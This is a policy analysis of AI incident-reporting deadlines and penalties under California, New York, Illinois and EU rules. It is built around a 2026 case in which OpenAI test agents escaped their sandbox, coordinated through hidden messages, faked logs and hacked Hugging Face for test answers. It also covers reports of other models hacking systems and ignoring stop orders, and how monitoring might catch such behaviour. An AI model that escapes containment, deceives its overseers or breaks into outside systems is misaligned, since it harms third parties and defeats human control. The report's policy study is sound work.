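| Before broad internal use | By 12 January (day 7) | Staff are about to use the model; results of early tests |
| Within 15 days of a finding | By 25 February (day 51) | The dangerous capability |
| Quarterly summary | By 1 April (day 86) | The company's summary of its assessment |
| Continuous access to records | From 5 January, if anyone looks | Logs and test results |

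The best time for notice is before internal use begins, because officials could ask about safeguards while the company could still easily change them. The state laws already require a company's framework to cover how it reviews its assessments before extensive internal use, but the company doesn't have to send the results to anyone at that point. Anthropic's 24-hour review shows that testing a model before giving it to staff need not cause much delay, but also that such a test can miss the worst problems.

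It may also be hard to say when internal use starts. Kwon and Casper argue that a model can move gradually from experiments to everyday work, with no single moment that amounts to deployment. This objection is fair against a vague standard such as "extensive" use. But Anthropic named the day it made Mythos available, and a law could use a similar event, such as the first time more than a set number of employees can run the model with access to company systems.

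Charnock and colleagues acknowledge that reporting at fixed intervals is the easiest to enforce. Reports that follow a significant change would be more informative but depend on companies monitoring themselves. They propose that a company report whenever its use of internal models changes significantly or every 90 days, whichever comes sooner. They also discuss a proposal to make the length of a report depend on how much the risk has grown. A quarter with no important changes might need only a short confirmation, while a large jump in capability would need a full report.

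This would shorten the wait in the example if a new hacking ability counted as a significant change, but companies would need a clear definition. Charnock and colleagues leave much of this to future work, though they suggest one possible test is whether the change invalidates the company's published argument that the model is safe. They also want companies to report new sensitive uses, such as letting a model change the code that trains its successor, even if the company thinks its existing safety argument covers them. They admit that frequent changes could lead companies to rush their reports.

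Continuous oversight could range from keeping records that officials can inspect to running automated monitoring alongside the model. It suits models that change every week, and it would make a company's delay in assessing a risk matter less. But it is the most expensive option, and officials would need enough expertise to understand what they saw. The study behind METR's *Frontier Risk Report* (2026) is probably the closest anyone has come to continuous oversight. The four companies gave METR access to their most capable internal models, but the study was voluntary, lasted a month, and used specialists whom a state emergency agency may struggle to hire.

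Companies have legitimate concerns about all four. Information about internal models could reveal a new training run long before release, or show competitors how a company allocates its computing power. Confidential reports reduce this risk but don't remove it. Charnock and colleagues expect most of the cost to come from setting up the process, after which companies could reuse their existing test results, but they did not measure the costs.

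The best option is probably to combine a short notice when broad internal use begins, a report within days of any finding that a model has a dangerous capability, and the existing quarterly summary. Officials would learn from the first notice that the model exists, so they would know whom to question if no findings followed. The quarterly summary would cover problems that emerge slowly, as they did with Mythos. Arnold and Llerena suggest something similar for incidents, with a simple notice first and the details later where a full report would get in the way of fixing the problem. New York's office might be able to add the initial notice and the report on dangerous capabilities under its power to consider further reporting requirements.

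## The Hugging Face intrusion of July 2026 measured against the deadlines

A model that OpenAI ran in-house and never meant to release was mainly responsible for the intrusion at Hugging Face. OpenAI later published dates for most of what its agents and staff did, so it is possible to work out when each law's incident deadline would have fallen.

### The sequence of events

OpenAI was testing how well several of its models could carry out cyberattacks. It ran the AI agents without safeguards that it uses in its products, in an environment with no direct internet access. The agents reached the internet anyway, shared their discoveries with one another, and broke into Hugging Face to look for the answers to the test. The San Francisco news site Mission Local reported that about 700 agents joined the attack. Nobody was injured. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) reported that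 the intruders had reached a limited set of internal datasets and several credentials, but the company found no sign that they had tampered with its public models.

Most of the dates below come from OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), which the company published on 26 August.

| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| 12 May | An agent leaves a message for other agents on an internal OpenAI service |
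| 26 May | An agent gains internet access that OpenAI had not allowed |
| Late May | An OpenAI team notices messages and unauthorised internet access |
| 4–5 July | Heavy agent traffic causes an outage, and OpenAI opens a security incident |
| 8 July | OpenAI has rebuilt the service, but agents regain internet access and resume their messages |
| 10–13 July | Agents break into Hugging Face |
| 16 July | Hugging Face discloses the intrusion |
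| 19 July | A security alert prompts OpenAI to investigate |
| 20 July | OpenAI links its agents to the intrusion |
| 21 July | OpenAI publicly discloses its involvement |
| 10 August | California legislators hold a hearing |

Accounts differ on how OpenAI found out. In its timeline, the company made the connection itself and then notified Hugging Face. But according to the California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief*, filed in November, OpenAI claims it learned of its loss of control only after Hugging Face informed it of the attack. If Hugging Face informed OpenAI before 20 July, any deadline that ran from OpenAI's knowledge would have started earlier.

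The independent investigation does not settle this. METR and Redwood Research, an AI safety research group, studied the agents' behaviour between 26 June and 13 July. Mission Local reported that they had agreed, at OpenAI's request, not to look into how effectively the company investigated the problem. The study also leaves out the two periods that matter most for deciding when a notification deadline starts to run, which are late May, when staff first noticed the agents' activity, and the week in which OpenAI learned of the attack.

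### Whether it was a critical safety incident

Soon after OpenAI's disclosure, Arnold and Llerena examined whether the intrusion met the states' shared definition of an incident. They ruled out the three kinds that require actual harm, which left deception of the developer. Deception counts only if it happens outside a test designed to elicit it and shows a materially higher catastrophic risk.

They thought the agents might have deceived OpenAI, but they could also see the agents as simply using every available means to solve the task. Public accounts in July did not show whether the agents had tried to hide what they were doing. The evidence of deception grew stronger in August, when, according to Mission Local, METR's report described agents faking parts of their own activity logs.

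Arnold and Llerena thought the exception for tests arguably did not apply, because OpenAI had designed the test to measure hacking in a controlled environment. KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law* reports, however, that SB 53 expressly excludes the kind of evaluation OpenAI was running. Arnold and Llerena's reading fits the wording better, since the exception covers only tests of deception.

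The increase in catastrophic risk is the hardest element to meet. Arnold and Llerena point out that most improvements in a model's abilities raise the potential consequences of its actions, and that this incident fell far short of mass injury or $1 billion in damage. The wording also requires the *deception* to demonstrate the higher risk. A regulator would need to show that faking logs helped the agents avoid control in a way that made a catastrophe more likely, and could not rely only on the agents' skill at breaking into Hugging Face.

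There is also a reasonable case for a report. The state laws list a cyberattack without meaningful human oversight among the ways a model could cause a catastrophe, and hundreds of agents had just carried one out. OpenAI itself called the incident a "warning shot" and wrote that its models were reaching a level of capability that could allow for "real loss of control". Those statements would make it awkward for the company to argue later that the incident showed no material increase in risk. By the end of August the case for a report was stronger than it had looked in July, though still uncertain. It also depends on whether the model was trained with more than 10^26 operations. OpenAI described the main model as comparable in scale to GPT-5.6 Sol, one of its leading models, but did not give its training compute.

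At the hearing on 10 August, Jonathan Snow, a deputy director at Cal OES, said that the intrusion "did not meet the threshold" for reporting. Mission Local does not report which element he thought was missing. OpenAI and the independent investigators published their detailed findings 16 days later, so unless Cal OES had private information, it reached its conclusion without the evidence about faked logs.

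A Cal OES spokesperson later told Mission Local that the law was never meant to cover all cybersecurity incidents at AI companies. That is true, and it is a good reason not to require a report when, for example, a criminal steals a company's customer records. It is less persuasive here because the company's own models carried out the attack.

Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who chairs the State Assembly's privacy committee, was less satisfied. She told the hearing that it was "unclear to date if anyone is actually complying with SB 53". According to Arnold and Llerena, part of the problem is that a developer often cannot tell whether an incident involved deception or showed a greater danger to the public until someone investigates it. They argue that a reporting duty should produce that information, whereas the state laws require a developer to have it before the duty applies.

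### When the reports would have been due

The table gives the ordinary deadlines for several possible starting dates, as if the intrusion had qualified in every jurisdiction and all the laws had been in force. The EU deadlines use the Code of Practice's five-day limit for serious cybersecurity breaches.

| If the clock started on | New York and Illinois (72 hours) | EU Code (5 days) | California (15 days) |
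|---|---|---|---|
| 26 May, first unauthorised internet access | 29 May | 31 May | 10 June |
| 5 July, security incident opened | 8 July | 10 July | 20 July |
| 16 July, Hugging Face's disclosure | 19 July | 21 July | 31 July |
| 21 July, OpenAI's disclosure | 24 July | 26 July | 5 August |

The deadlines could have run from 26 May only if the agents' earlier misbehaviour qualified as an incident in its own right, since the attack on Hugging Face did not happen until July. Every report would then have been due at least 30 days before the break-in. But it is harder to argue that agents leaving each other messages and getting online showed a materially higher catastrophic risk.

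OpenAI might also dispute that it knew enough in May. One team had seen the warning signs, but the company says the leaders who handled the July outage did not know about the agents' message board or understand how significant the communication was. Courts generally attribute employees' knowledge to their company, so OpenAI would do better to argue that the facts were not yet serious enough.

The 5 July date has the same weakness. OpenAI knew by then that agents had misused an internal service, but the agents had not yet attacked Hugging Face.

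The case for 16 July is also weak if OpenAI's account is correct. Hugging Face had announced that an autonomous AI system had attacked it, but OpenAI had not connected its own agents with the attack. The date would matter if records showed that Hugging Face, or anyone else, had told OpenAI of the connection by then.

The best-supported starting date is 20 July, when OpenAI says it made the link. New York and Illinois would then have required a report by 23 July, the EU Code by 25 July and California by 4 August. OpenAI published its first account on 21 July, before any of these deadlines. Senator Wiener believes that SB 1047, which Governor Newsom vetoed, would have covered the intrusion. The bill's 72-hour deadline would also have expired on 23 July.

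### What OpenAI told the AI Office

European officials told reporters on 31 July that OpenAI and Anthropic had informed the Commission of their incidents before they became public, according to a Reuters story carried by Euronext. If OpenAI made the link on 20 July and published on 21 July, it must have told the Commission within about a day of finding out. The officials' account conflicts with Brando Benifei's complaint that the EU had learned of the intrusion from a blog post, unless he did not know about the private briefing.

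A briefing is not necessarily a formal report, and one official said that the companies would provide more information and the Commission would see whether it needed to "follow up more formally". The incident report that the Commission confirmed in September concerned the German website, according to Reuters' *OpenAI has sent EU incident report on hijacked German website, Commission says*. The Commission would not say when OpenAI had sent it. If the clock started on 20 July, a formal report on the Hugging Face intrusion would have been due under the Code by 25 July, and a report filed that day would have needed a first update by 22 August. OpenAI published its full technical report on 26 August.

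OpenAI may not have owed the AI Office any report. In *The OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident*, Küsters, a digital policy expert at the think tank CEP, argues that the AI Act's reporting duty probably doesn't cover the intrusion, because the duty applies to providers of models already on the market and the Act exempts testing before a model reaches the market. Küsters wants the Commission to clarify how companies should report incidents from such tests.

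His argument is strongest for the unreleased research model. But GPT-5.6 Sol also took part, and according to OpenAI's August account, agents running on it copied some private evaluation data from Hugging Face into a public dataset. If OpenAI was already offering Sol in the EU, the exemption for testing before market entry should not cover that model's part in the attack. OpenAI could still argue that the harm was not serious enough to report.

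The public statements also show that an early report can be wrong about a fact that affects the duty to report. When OpenAI (2026) first disclosed the intrusion on 21 July, it described the more capable model as "pre-release". A week later, it clarified that the model was an internal research prototype it had never intended to release. The distinction could decide whether the AI Act applies. A company with a five-day deadline would do better to report on time and correct the details later than to wait until it was sure of them.

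The Next Web's *OpenAI confirms the wiki incident and promises a disclosure framework within weeks* reports that OpenAI followed its normal security procedures after the Hugging Face intrusion but considered its agents' takeover of the German website an instance of misalignment, similar to others it had already shared. The agents had written about 18,000 posts on the website over two months, and outside researchers found them. The Next Web's *OpenAI has filed an EU incident report on the hijacked German wiki* notes that when a model misbehaves but causes no measurable harm, no deadline clearly applies. A company's internal label for an event could therefore affect whether anyone checks for a legal deadline.

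### Other companies' disclosures and OpenAI's request

On 30 July, Anthropic disclosed that some of its Claude models had hacked into three companies' systems during cybersecurity tests. Meta also disclosed that its AI had gained unauthorised access to an outside organisation's systems. According to Mission Local, SB 53 did not cover these incidents either.

OpenAI later reported that Britain's AI Security Institute had told it on 3 August about 19 other events in which models exceeded the permitted scope of a test. Two involved GPT-5.6 Sol, and the rest involved another company's models. All 19 took place in simulated networks, so they are better seen as near misses than as attacks.

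*Attorney General Brenna Bird Leads Coalition Demanding Transparency from OpenAI* (Iowa Attorney General, 2026) announced on 3 August that 15 states were seeking answers directly from the company. *AI companies get information requests from EU on safety, transparency measures* (Borak, 2026) reported that later that month the European Commission sent its first information requests under the AI Act to more than 30 companies.

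OpenAI, which had opposed SB 1047, asked California to strengthen SB 53, in part by adding a duty to monitor training and evaluation for serious incidents. The intrusion gives this proposal some support, because OpenAI had not been running its monitors for models' written reasoning during the evaluations involved. It later tested its current monitoring system on the records and concluded that the system would have alerted the security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face.

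That result may be too optimistic, because OpenAI had used what it learned from the incident to improve its monitors. Küsters also doubts that success in hindsight shows such monitoring would work in practice. A warning sign that is clear in one record may be hard to pick out among millions as they arrive, and a system that raises too many false alarms is of little use. He notes that OpenAI's first useful clue came from an outage.

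A monitoring duty would help a company discover incidents, but it would not make more of them reportable unless the legislature also changed the definition. OpenAI promised in September to publish a voluntary framework for disclosing misalignment incidents. Tyler Johnston, founder of the AI watchdog the Midas Project, told Fortune (2026) that voluntary disclosure "has its limits" and that expanding the existing laws would be a more durable solution.

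### California's subpoenas and lawsuit

California's Attorney General, Rob Bonta, opened an investigation and subpoenaed OpenAI. According to his complaint, the company told his office that it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. He alleges that OpenAI refused to give details of all the incidents it knew about, and that it answered the subpoenas mainly with public information, blog posts and redacted copies of a few dozen messages to outsiders.

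Bonta sued the company in San Francisco Superior Court on 16 November. The complaint's caption cites two long-standing parts of California law and does not cite SB 53:

- **Unfair competition.** Section 17200 of the Business and Professions Code prohibits unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business practices. Bonta alleges that OpenAI misled the public about its safeguards and failed to follow its own policies.
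- **Public nuisance.** The Civil Code lets public officials act against conduct that endangers the community. Bonta argues that unsafe testing puts anyone who relies on a computer connected to the internet at risk.

He wants the court to order changes to OpenAI's practices, impose civil penalties and make the company give up profits from conduct he calls risky. An OpenAI spokesperson replied that the lawsuit appeared to single the company out over a problem that every major AI lab had identified (Boone (2026), in *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*). The spokesperson also pointed to the reports OpenAI had published and the safeguards it had strengthened since July.

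Bonta's choice of laws is consistent with Cal OES's view that OpenAI owed the state no incident report, but it doesn't prove that he shares that view. Neither of his grounds requires him to show that the intrusion was a critical safety incident. Four nonprofit organisations also used the unfair competition law in November to sue Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX. Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026) lists other alleged incidents, including access to an Australian government healthcare database and a false report to the Philadelphia police.

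### What a deadline could have changed

No incident deadline could have stopped the attack once it began. According to Bonta's complaint, the attack lasted roughly two and a half days, so even a 72-hour deadline counted from the first unauthorised access would have fallen after it ended. OpenAI did not make the connection until a week after the agents' main activity at Hugging Face, and by then Hugging Face had detected and stopped the intrusion on its own.

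A faster internal response would have been more useful. Under OpenAI's new procedures, staff who receive one of the most severe alerts should pause the activity if they cannot confirm within 30 minutes that the alert is a false alarm. A legal duty to report might encourage companies to adopt such rules, but 30 minutes is a better limit than three days for agents that can break into several systems over a weekend.

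A deadline would not have informed the public any sooner either. OpenAI disclosed its involvement the day after it made the link, and its first post contained far more than the short statement SB 53 requires. A mandatory report would at least not have depended on the company's willingness to publish. But the state forms have no question about when a developer first noticed a problem, which is the main thing outsiders still want to know about this case.

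A duty to report the signs that staff noticed in late May could have made more difference. Someone at OpenAI would have had to decide within days how serious the signs were, and the people who handled the July outage might then have known about the agents' earlier messages. The report is less likely to have led state officials to prevent the attack. OpenAI's own security team repaired the affected service in July and let the tests resume, but the agents got back online. Officials with only a brief description of the May events would have had even less information than that team.

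California would probably have gained more from widening the definition of a reportable incident than from shortening the deadline. The state learned of more than 80 losses of control only because its Attorney General investigated. SB 53 requires developers to report a loss of control only if it causes death or injury, or if the event meets the definition in another way. If the law had required a report of each one within 15 days, Cal OES would have received the reports one at a time, and reports of any that OpenAI discovered before late June would have arrived before the agents attacked Hugging Face.

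## Meeting several deadlines at once

From 1 January 2027, a developer that sells its models in Europe and the three states could have to report a single incident to six recipients: the police or another safety authority, the AI Office, DIGIT in New York, two offices in Illinois, and Cal OES. The deadlines range from one to fifteen days, and the longest report may be due before the shorter ones.

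### A calendar for one incident

Suppose an electricity company in Marseille uses AI agents to plan repairs. The agents run on a frontier model from a San Francisco developer that has signed the EU's Code of Practice. The agents appear to ignore an order to stop, break into a substation's control system and destroy transformers that will take months to replace. A technician dies. The developer has enough facts for a reasonable belief at 9 a.m. on Friday 4 June 2027, while the agents are still running.

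Under state law, this incident appears to be a loss of control that caused a death. In the EU, it fits three of the Code's categories: irreversible disruption of infrastructure, a cyberattack and a death. The table is based on the assumption that every reporting period starts at the same hour.

| Time allowed | Last moment (California time) | Filing |
|---|---|---|
| 24 hours | Saturday 5 June, 9 a.m. | Warning to an appropriate authority, because lives are still at risk |
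| 2 days | Sunday 6 June | Initial EU report: infrastructure |
| 72 hours | Monday 7 June, 9 a.m. | Reports to New York and to both Illinois offices |
| 5 days | Wednesday 9 June | Initial EU report: cyberattack |
| 10 days | Monday 14 June | Initial EU report: death |
| 15 days | Saturday 19 June | Report to California |
| 4 weeks after the initial EU report | Sunday 4 July | First EU update, if the developer filed on 6 June |

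One EU report can cover all three harms, so in practice the developer must meet the Sunday deadline and can ignore the two later ones. The Code sets its deadlines in days but doesn't specify whether a day means 24 hours. On a cautious reading, the report is due by 9 a.m. on Sunday in San Francisco, which is 6 p.m. in Brussels. If the electricity company had been able to restore power without rebuilding anything, the two-day limit would probably not have applied, and the New York and Illinois reports would have been due first.

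A single warning might satisfy the 24-hour rule in all three states. The rule requires an authority that is "appropriate based on the nature of that incident", but does not require it to be in the state or even in the United States, so the French police would seem to qualify. A careful developer would also call an American agency, since a second call takes little effort.

### Events that count in only one place

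The Marseille incident is unusually easy because it qualifies everywhere. Many events would not.

| Event | The three states | EU Code of Practice |
|---|---|---|
| A thief copies the model's weights and nobody is hurt | Not reportable | 5 days, though a company might dispute it |
| A developer loses control of a model, which gives a worker a minor burn | Reportable | Probably not reportable |
| A model deceives its developer in a way that shows materially higher catastrophic risk, without causing harm | Reportable | Probably not reportable |
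| A model gives expert help to attackers who kill 12 people with a chemical weapon | Doubtful | 10 days |
| A model's involvement leads to a serious breach of fundamental-rights duties | Not reportable on that ground | 15 days |

A developer therefore has to apply each definition of "incident" separately, rather than decide once and notify every regulator. It should also record why it decided not to file in a given jurisdiction, because an official there who later learns of the event from another government will probably ask.

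### Reusing one report for another

The three state forms require the same four items, so one set of answers will work for all of them. The EU's initial report requires much more detail. Since that report is due on Sunday, the Marseille developer should write it first and take the state answers from it.

Developers need to word parts of these reports carefully. On the state forms, a developer must explain why the event qualifies as a critical safety incident, so it has to tell New York that it believes someone lost control of its model. Its EU report can describe the same events without that phrase. For signatories, the Code also includes a statement that a report is not an admission of wrongdoing. The reporting provisions in CounselStack's copy of the California law and in the New York State Senate's text contain no similar statement.

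The first account will sometimes be wrong. Suppose that on 12 June the developer discovers that an employee of the electricity company ordered the agents to attack the substation, then forged the record of a stop order. The agents had obeyed their user, so arguably nobody had lost control of the model. The death still makes this a serious incident in the EU, but one death is far below the states' threshold for a catastrophic risk. The developer might conclude that it has nothing to report to California by 19 June, although it has already told New York and Illinois that a critical safety incident occurred.

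Saying nothing to California would be a mistake, because DIGIT can share the first report with other governments. Cal OES might then hear about a loss of control from New York and wonder why the developer had not told it. It would be safer to send the same correction to every regulator on the same day, with a short explanation for Cal OES. A developer that knows its account is wrong has little reason to wait, even though the states make amended reports optional and the EU would not require its update until 4 July.

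The developer can also reduce the problem by separating observations from explanations. "The log shows a stop order at 7.40, and the agents sent commands to the substation at 7.52" would remain true after 12 June, while "The agents ignored a stop order" would not. The states' good-faith exception should protect an honest mistake, but a guess presented as fact would be harder to defend.

Once the developer has filed elsewhere, the extra time California allows for getting the facts right is less useful, because other officials already have the developer's first account. The developer might as well file in California on Monday too.

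### Deemed compliance, step by step

All three states have a provision that could eventually replace their own incident report with a federal one. In California it would work like this:

1. Cal OES adopts a regulation designating a federal law, regulation or guidance document. The federal standard for incident reporting must be substantially equivalent to California's or stricter, and it must be intended to assess, detect or mitigate catastrophic risk.
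2. A developer declares to Cal OES that it intends to comply by meeting that standard.
3. California then deems the developer compliant, to the extent that it meets the federal standard.
4. If the developer fails to meet the standard, it violates California's law.
5. The arrangement ends when the developer withdraws its declaration or Cal OES revokes the designation, which it must do if the standard no longer qualifies.

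The fourth step could lead a developer to break California law unexpectedly. If a developer chose to follow a federal standard that allowed 72 hours and reported on day five, it would violate California law even though California's own deadline was still ten days away. In exchange for that risk, it would write one report instead of two.

A designated standard can be a non-binding federal "guidance document", which California could then enforce against a developer that opted in. But the provision sets no notice period for opting out, so a developer about to miss a 72-hour limit in federal guidance could apparently withdraw its declaration and return to California's 15-day limit.

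New York uses almost the same steps, but it also requires the developer to send DIGIT a copy of its federal report when it sends the original. California has no such requirement, and the federal standard does not have to require a report to the state. So Cal OES could stop learning of incidents that it now hears about directly, unless a federal agency chose to pass them on.

In Illinois, according to Davis Wright Tremaine, a federal standard qualifies only if it also mandates third-party audits at least as rigorous as the state's own. If a federal rule copied Illinois's 72-hour deadline but did not require audits, the developer would still have to file in Illinois.

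In California and New York, deemed compliance covers incident reports only. A large developer would still owe both states its internal-use summaries.

No state appears to have designated a federal standard, and there is little to designate. Congress has not passed an incident-reporting law for frontier models, and the voluntary scheme that President Trump set up in June 2026 concerns access to models before release. The New York and Illinois provisions are not yet in force.

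The deemed-compliance provisions don't let a company satisfy the American duties by meeting the European one, or the reverse. California and New York can designate only *federal* documents, which rules out the AI Act and its Code. The AI Act lets companies rely on European codes and standards, not on a filing with California. A federal agency could in theory copy the Code's deadlines into American guidance. California might accept them, because none exceeds its own limit of 15 days, but New York could hardly treat the Code's ten-day deadline for reporting a death as equivalent to its own 72 hours.

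### Pre-emption and the deadlines in the federal bills

Congress could make much of this unnecessary by passing a law that overrides, or pre-empts, the state laws. According to CSIS, the White House recommended in July 2025 limiting AI funding for states with burdensome AI rules, and in March 2026 it recommended that Congress pre-empt existing and future state AI laws. Neither these recommendations nor the litigation task force of December 2025 created a federal notification deadline or suspended a state one.

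Attempts at legislation began with a broad draft from Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) reported in June that a safety group thought the draft did too little about the dangers of advanced AI. The pair then turned one part of the draft into a separate bill, according to the Washington Examiner's *Bipartisan AI oversight bill introduced in House*. That bill, the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), is the main one now before Congress.

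Under the July text, a frontier developer would have to report a critical safety incident to the Department of Commerce within 72 hours of learning facts that support a reasonable belief that one had occurred. If the incident posed an imminent risk of death or serious injury, the developer would have to tell a law enforcement agency within 24 hours of discovering it. These deadlines are essentially the same as Illinois's, but would apply nationally.

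The bill defines an incident more broadly than the states do. Theft of a model's weights and loss of control would both count even if nobody was hurt. *Congress moves at tech pace*, a post on the forum LessWrong, points out that three of the four kinds of incident would require no harm. It suggests that any model that broke out of its test environment would trigger a federal report. That is plausible, but neither the bill nor the states define "loss of control", and a developer could argue that it had contained a brief escape before losing control.

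If the change had been in force in 2026, OpenAI would probably have had to report the Hugging Face intrusion by 23 July, provided the model passed the compute threshold. It might also have had to report many of the more than 80 losses of control that California learned about only by subpoena.

The bill's effect on the state deadlines depends on what "new" means in Section 9, which would stop states from adopting or enforcing requirements that impose "new substantive obligations" on developers in certain areas, including incident reporting. The *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) from Rep. Lori Trahan's office names SB 53, the RAISE Act and SB 315 as the kind of law the clause targets. But the Foundation for American Innovation, in a commentary that supports the bill, describes it as taking precedence over new state laws, and SB 53 will not be new by the time Congress votes.

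"New" could mean later than the federal act, or additional to what the federal act requires. The word "enforce" supports the second meaning, since a state can only enforce a law it already has. Trahan's summary supports it too, though a court would give more weight to the text. If a court adopted the first meaning, the Marseille developer would have to report to both Commerce and the states, and deemed compliance would then matter a great deal. Congress could avoid the dispute by naming the three laws in the bill.

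Commerce would have 180 days after enactment to set up the system for receiving incident reports, but Section 9 has no delayed start date. If Section 9 overrode the state laws immediately, a developer could have an incident in the first six months when no state was entitled to a report and the federal system was not yet ready to accept one.

State attorneys general could still opt in to receive the federal reports, under regulations that the bill allows but does not require Commerce to write. States could also keep enforcing general laws that don't target AI developers, which should protect claims like California's unfair-competition and nuisance claims against OpenAI.

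LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026) shows that the bill was introduced and referred to two House committees on 23 July, with no later action by September. That month Saxena (2026), in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*, reported that none of those 11 bills had reached the House floor. According to Targeted News Service, Trahan released a summary of an updated FRONTIER Act on 19 November and said that the full text would follow. The July wording may therefore change.

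A rival House bill, Representative Nathaniel Moran's *AI Incident Reporting Act* (2026), would set a longer deadline, giving companies up to seven days after discovering certain dangerous incidents to notify Commerce. Commerce would have to tell Congress about the most serious threats within 48 hours, PYMNTS reported. The bill also covers some near misses, in which luck rather than the developer's safeguards prevented serious harm. For example, a model might give a user working instructions for an attack that the user had no wish to carry out. None of the other American laws or bills with a set deadline clearly covers that case.

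In the Senate, John Thune, Ted Cruz and Amy Klobuchar have been negotiating a bill that would override state laws and let the government block unsafe models. They had published no text by mid-September (Stan, 2026, *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*), so there was no public notification deadline to compare. Anthropic has circulated its own bill, which Politico published on 16 October. The Next Web reported that Anthropic's bill would override some state laws, and that the company called the wording of that provision "not precise enough" and promised to rewrite it.

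### One national clock or several

The Office of Rep. Jay Obernolte presents the FRONTIER Act as a way to prevent "a patchwork of state regulations". This has appeal in the first three days of an incident. If the bill clearly replaced the state duties, the Marseille developer would send one report to Commerce on Monday instead of reporting to four state offices over two weeks, and would have fewer accounts to keep consistent. Commerce could probably hire specialists more easily than the states, and fewer government servers would hold descriptions of security holes.

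MultiState's *State AI Safety Laws Expand as Illinois Adopts Third-Party Oversight* (2026) calls the three state laws' definitions and requirements nearly identical. It also reports that OpenAI has endorsed the laws as the basis for a national standard built from the states up, which the company calls "reverse federalism". Because every form has the same four questions, the second and third state filings should take hours, not weeks. The hard part is finding out what happened, which a developer has to do regardless of how many offices it must notify.

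Having several deadlines also protects against the loss of any one of them. President Trump ended the 2023 reporting scheme on his first day back in office, when no state law existed to replace it. A single federal duty would face the same risk, and could also be weakened without new legislation. The FRONTIER Act would let Commerce raise the compute threshold by regulation but not lower it, so officials could reduce the number of covered models without Congress but could not increase it. CSIS adds that states can test policies. Illinois tried a mandatory audit after California and New York had dropped the idea, and the House bill now includes one.

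The effect of a national deadline would also depend on its length. A 72-hour federal deadline would speed up reporting in California and change little in New York or Illinois. A seven-day deadline that overrode the state laws would give developers more than twice as long as New York and Illinois will allow from January.

On balance, the case for a single report is stronger than the case for a single recipient. Congress could set one definition, one form and a 72-hour limit, and require developers to send the states a copy when they file. Developers would have one report to write and correct, and a state could still act on it if the federal government did not. New York's deemed-compliance provision already includes the copying requirement.

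## Penalties for late or missing notifications

If a large developer never reports a critical safety incident to California, a court can make it pay at most $1 million. For a company with $20 billion in annual revenue, that is 0.005% of revenue. The European Commission could fine the same company up to 3% of its annual revenue, or $600 million, for hiding a serious incident from the AI Office.

### The maximum penalties

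| Law | Who acts | Maximum | Who is exposed |
|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 53 | Attorney General, by suing | $1 million per violation | Large frontier developers |
| New York RAISE Act (from January 2027) | Attorney General, by suing | $1 million for the first violation, $3 million for each later one | Large frontier developers |
| Illinois SB 315 (from January 2027) | Attorney General, by suing | $1 million for the first violation, $3 million for each later one | Large frontier developers |
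| Illinois SB 315, disclosure statements only | State emergency management agency, after a hearing | $1,000 a day | Developers that must file one |
| EU AI Act | European Commission | 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | All providers of general-purpose models |

California can penalize a company that "fails to report an incident as required". A late report should count as such a failure, since the deadline is part of what the law requires. The Attorney General must sue to impose the penalty, according to Public.Law's *Business and Professions Code section 22757.15*, so Cal OES cannot impose it on its own.

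Legislators first proposed much larger penalties. SB 1047, which Governor Newsom vetoed, would have capped them at 10% of the cost of a model's computing power for a first violation and 30% for later ones, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53*. For a model that cost $200 million to train, the caps would have been $20 million and $60 million. The RAISE Act originally allowed up to $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones. SB 53 also had a $10 million maximum until amendments cut it to $1 million, according to the California State Assembly analysis.

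### Smaller developers

New York requires every frontier developer to report critical safety incidents, but the penalty clause in the New York State Senate's *Section 1427* (2026) covers only large developers. California and Illinois have the same gap. If a start-up with $40 million in revenue lost control of its frontier model, a worker died and the company told nobody, it would break the law in all three states but face none of these penalties.

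In January 2026, LawAI's *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53* counted only two publicly known frontier developers, OpenAI and xAI, and classified only OpenAI as large. By that classification, xAI had to report incidents to California, but SB 53 set no penalty for failing to do so.

A fast-growing company can also avoid penalties, because the revenue test uses revenue from the preceding calendar year. If its revenue rose from $400 million in 2026 to $2 billion in 2027, it would not count as large until January 2028, so the penalties would not apply to a report it missed in 2027.

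Sparing small companies a million-dollar penalty is understandable, but a model's danger doesn't depend on its developer's revenue. State attorneys general might be able to use other laws. For example, California's unfair competition law could cover a breach of SB 53, although its usual civil penalty is at most $2,500 per violation. A court order to file the missing report would probably be more useful.

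The EU has no such gap. The Commission could fine a provider with €40 million in turnover up to €15 million, which is 37.5% of its turnover.

### Whether each day late is a separate violation

None of the three states sets a daily penalty for a late incident report. California's neighbouring law on AI transparency, *Cal. Bus. & Prof. Code § 22757.4*, treats each day as a separate violation with a $5,000 penalty, so a court would probably infer that the legislature left a daily penalty out of SB 53 on purpose. The Illinois act itself sets a daily penalty for a missing disclosure statement but not for a missing incident report.

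A late report is probably one violation, whether it arrives a day or a year late. A company that has just missed its deadline therefore has little reason to hurry, and may stay silent and hope that nobody finds out.

An attorney general could still allege several violations over one incident. In California and New York, a company might report late, break the incident procedures in its own framework and make a misleading statement about the risk. In Illinois, which won't require a framework until 2028, it might report late and make a misleading statement. If courts treated every violation after the first as a "later" one, the maximum penalty would be $3 million in California, $7 million in New York and $4 million in Illinois, for a total of $14 million, or 0.07% of $20 billion.

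Failing to file routine paperwork could carry a higher maximum penalty than concealing a fatal loss of control. Each internal-use summary is a separate document, so a company that owed four in a year and sent none could face up to $4 million in California and $10 million in each of the other two states, or $24 million in total. A court should still set the actual amounts according to severity.

The EU has no daily rate either. The European Commission's *Article 101* mentions a "periodic penalty payment" but doesn't provide for one. Lateness still matters, because the Commission must consider how long an infringement lasted. It normally has five years to impose a fine, but for continuing conduct that period starts only when the conduct stops, under the European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026). If failing to file a notice counts as continuing conduct,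 a provider can't avoid a fine by staying silent for five years.

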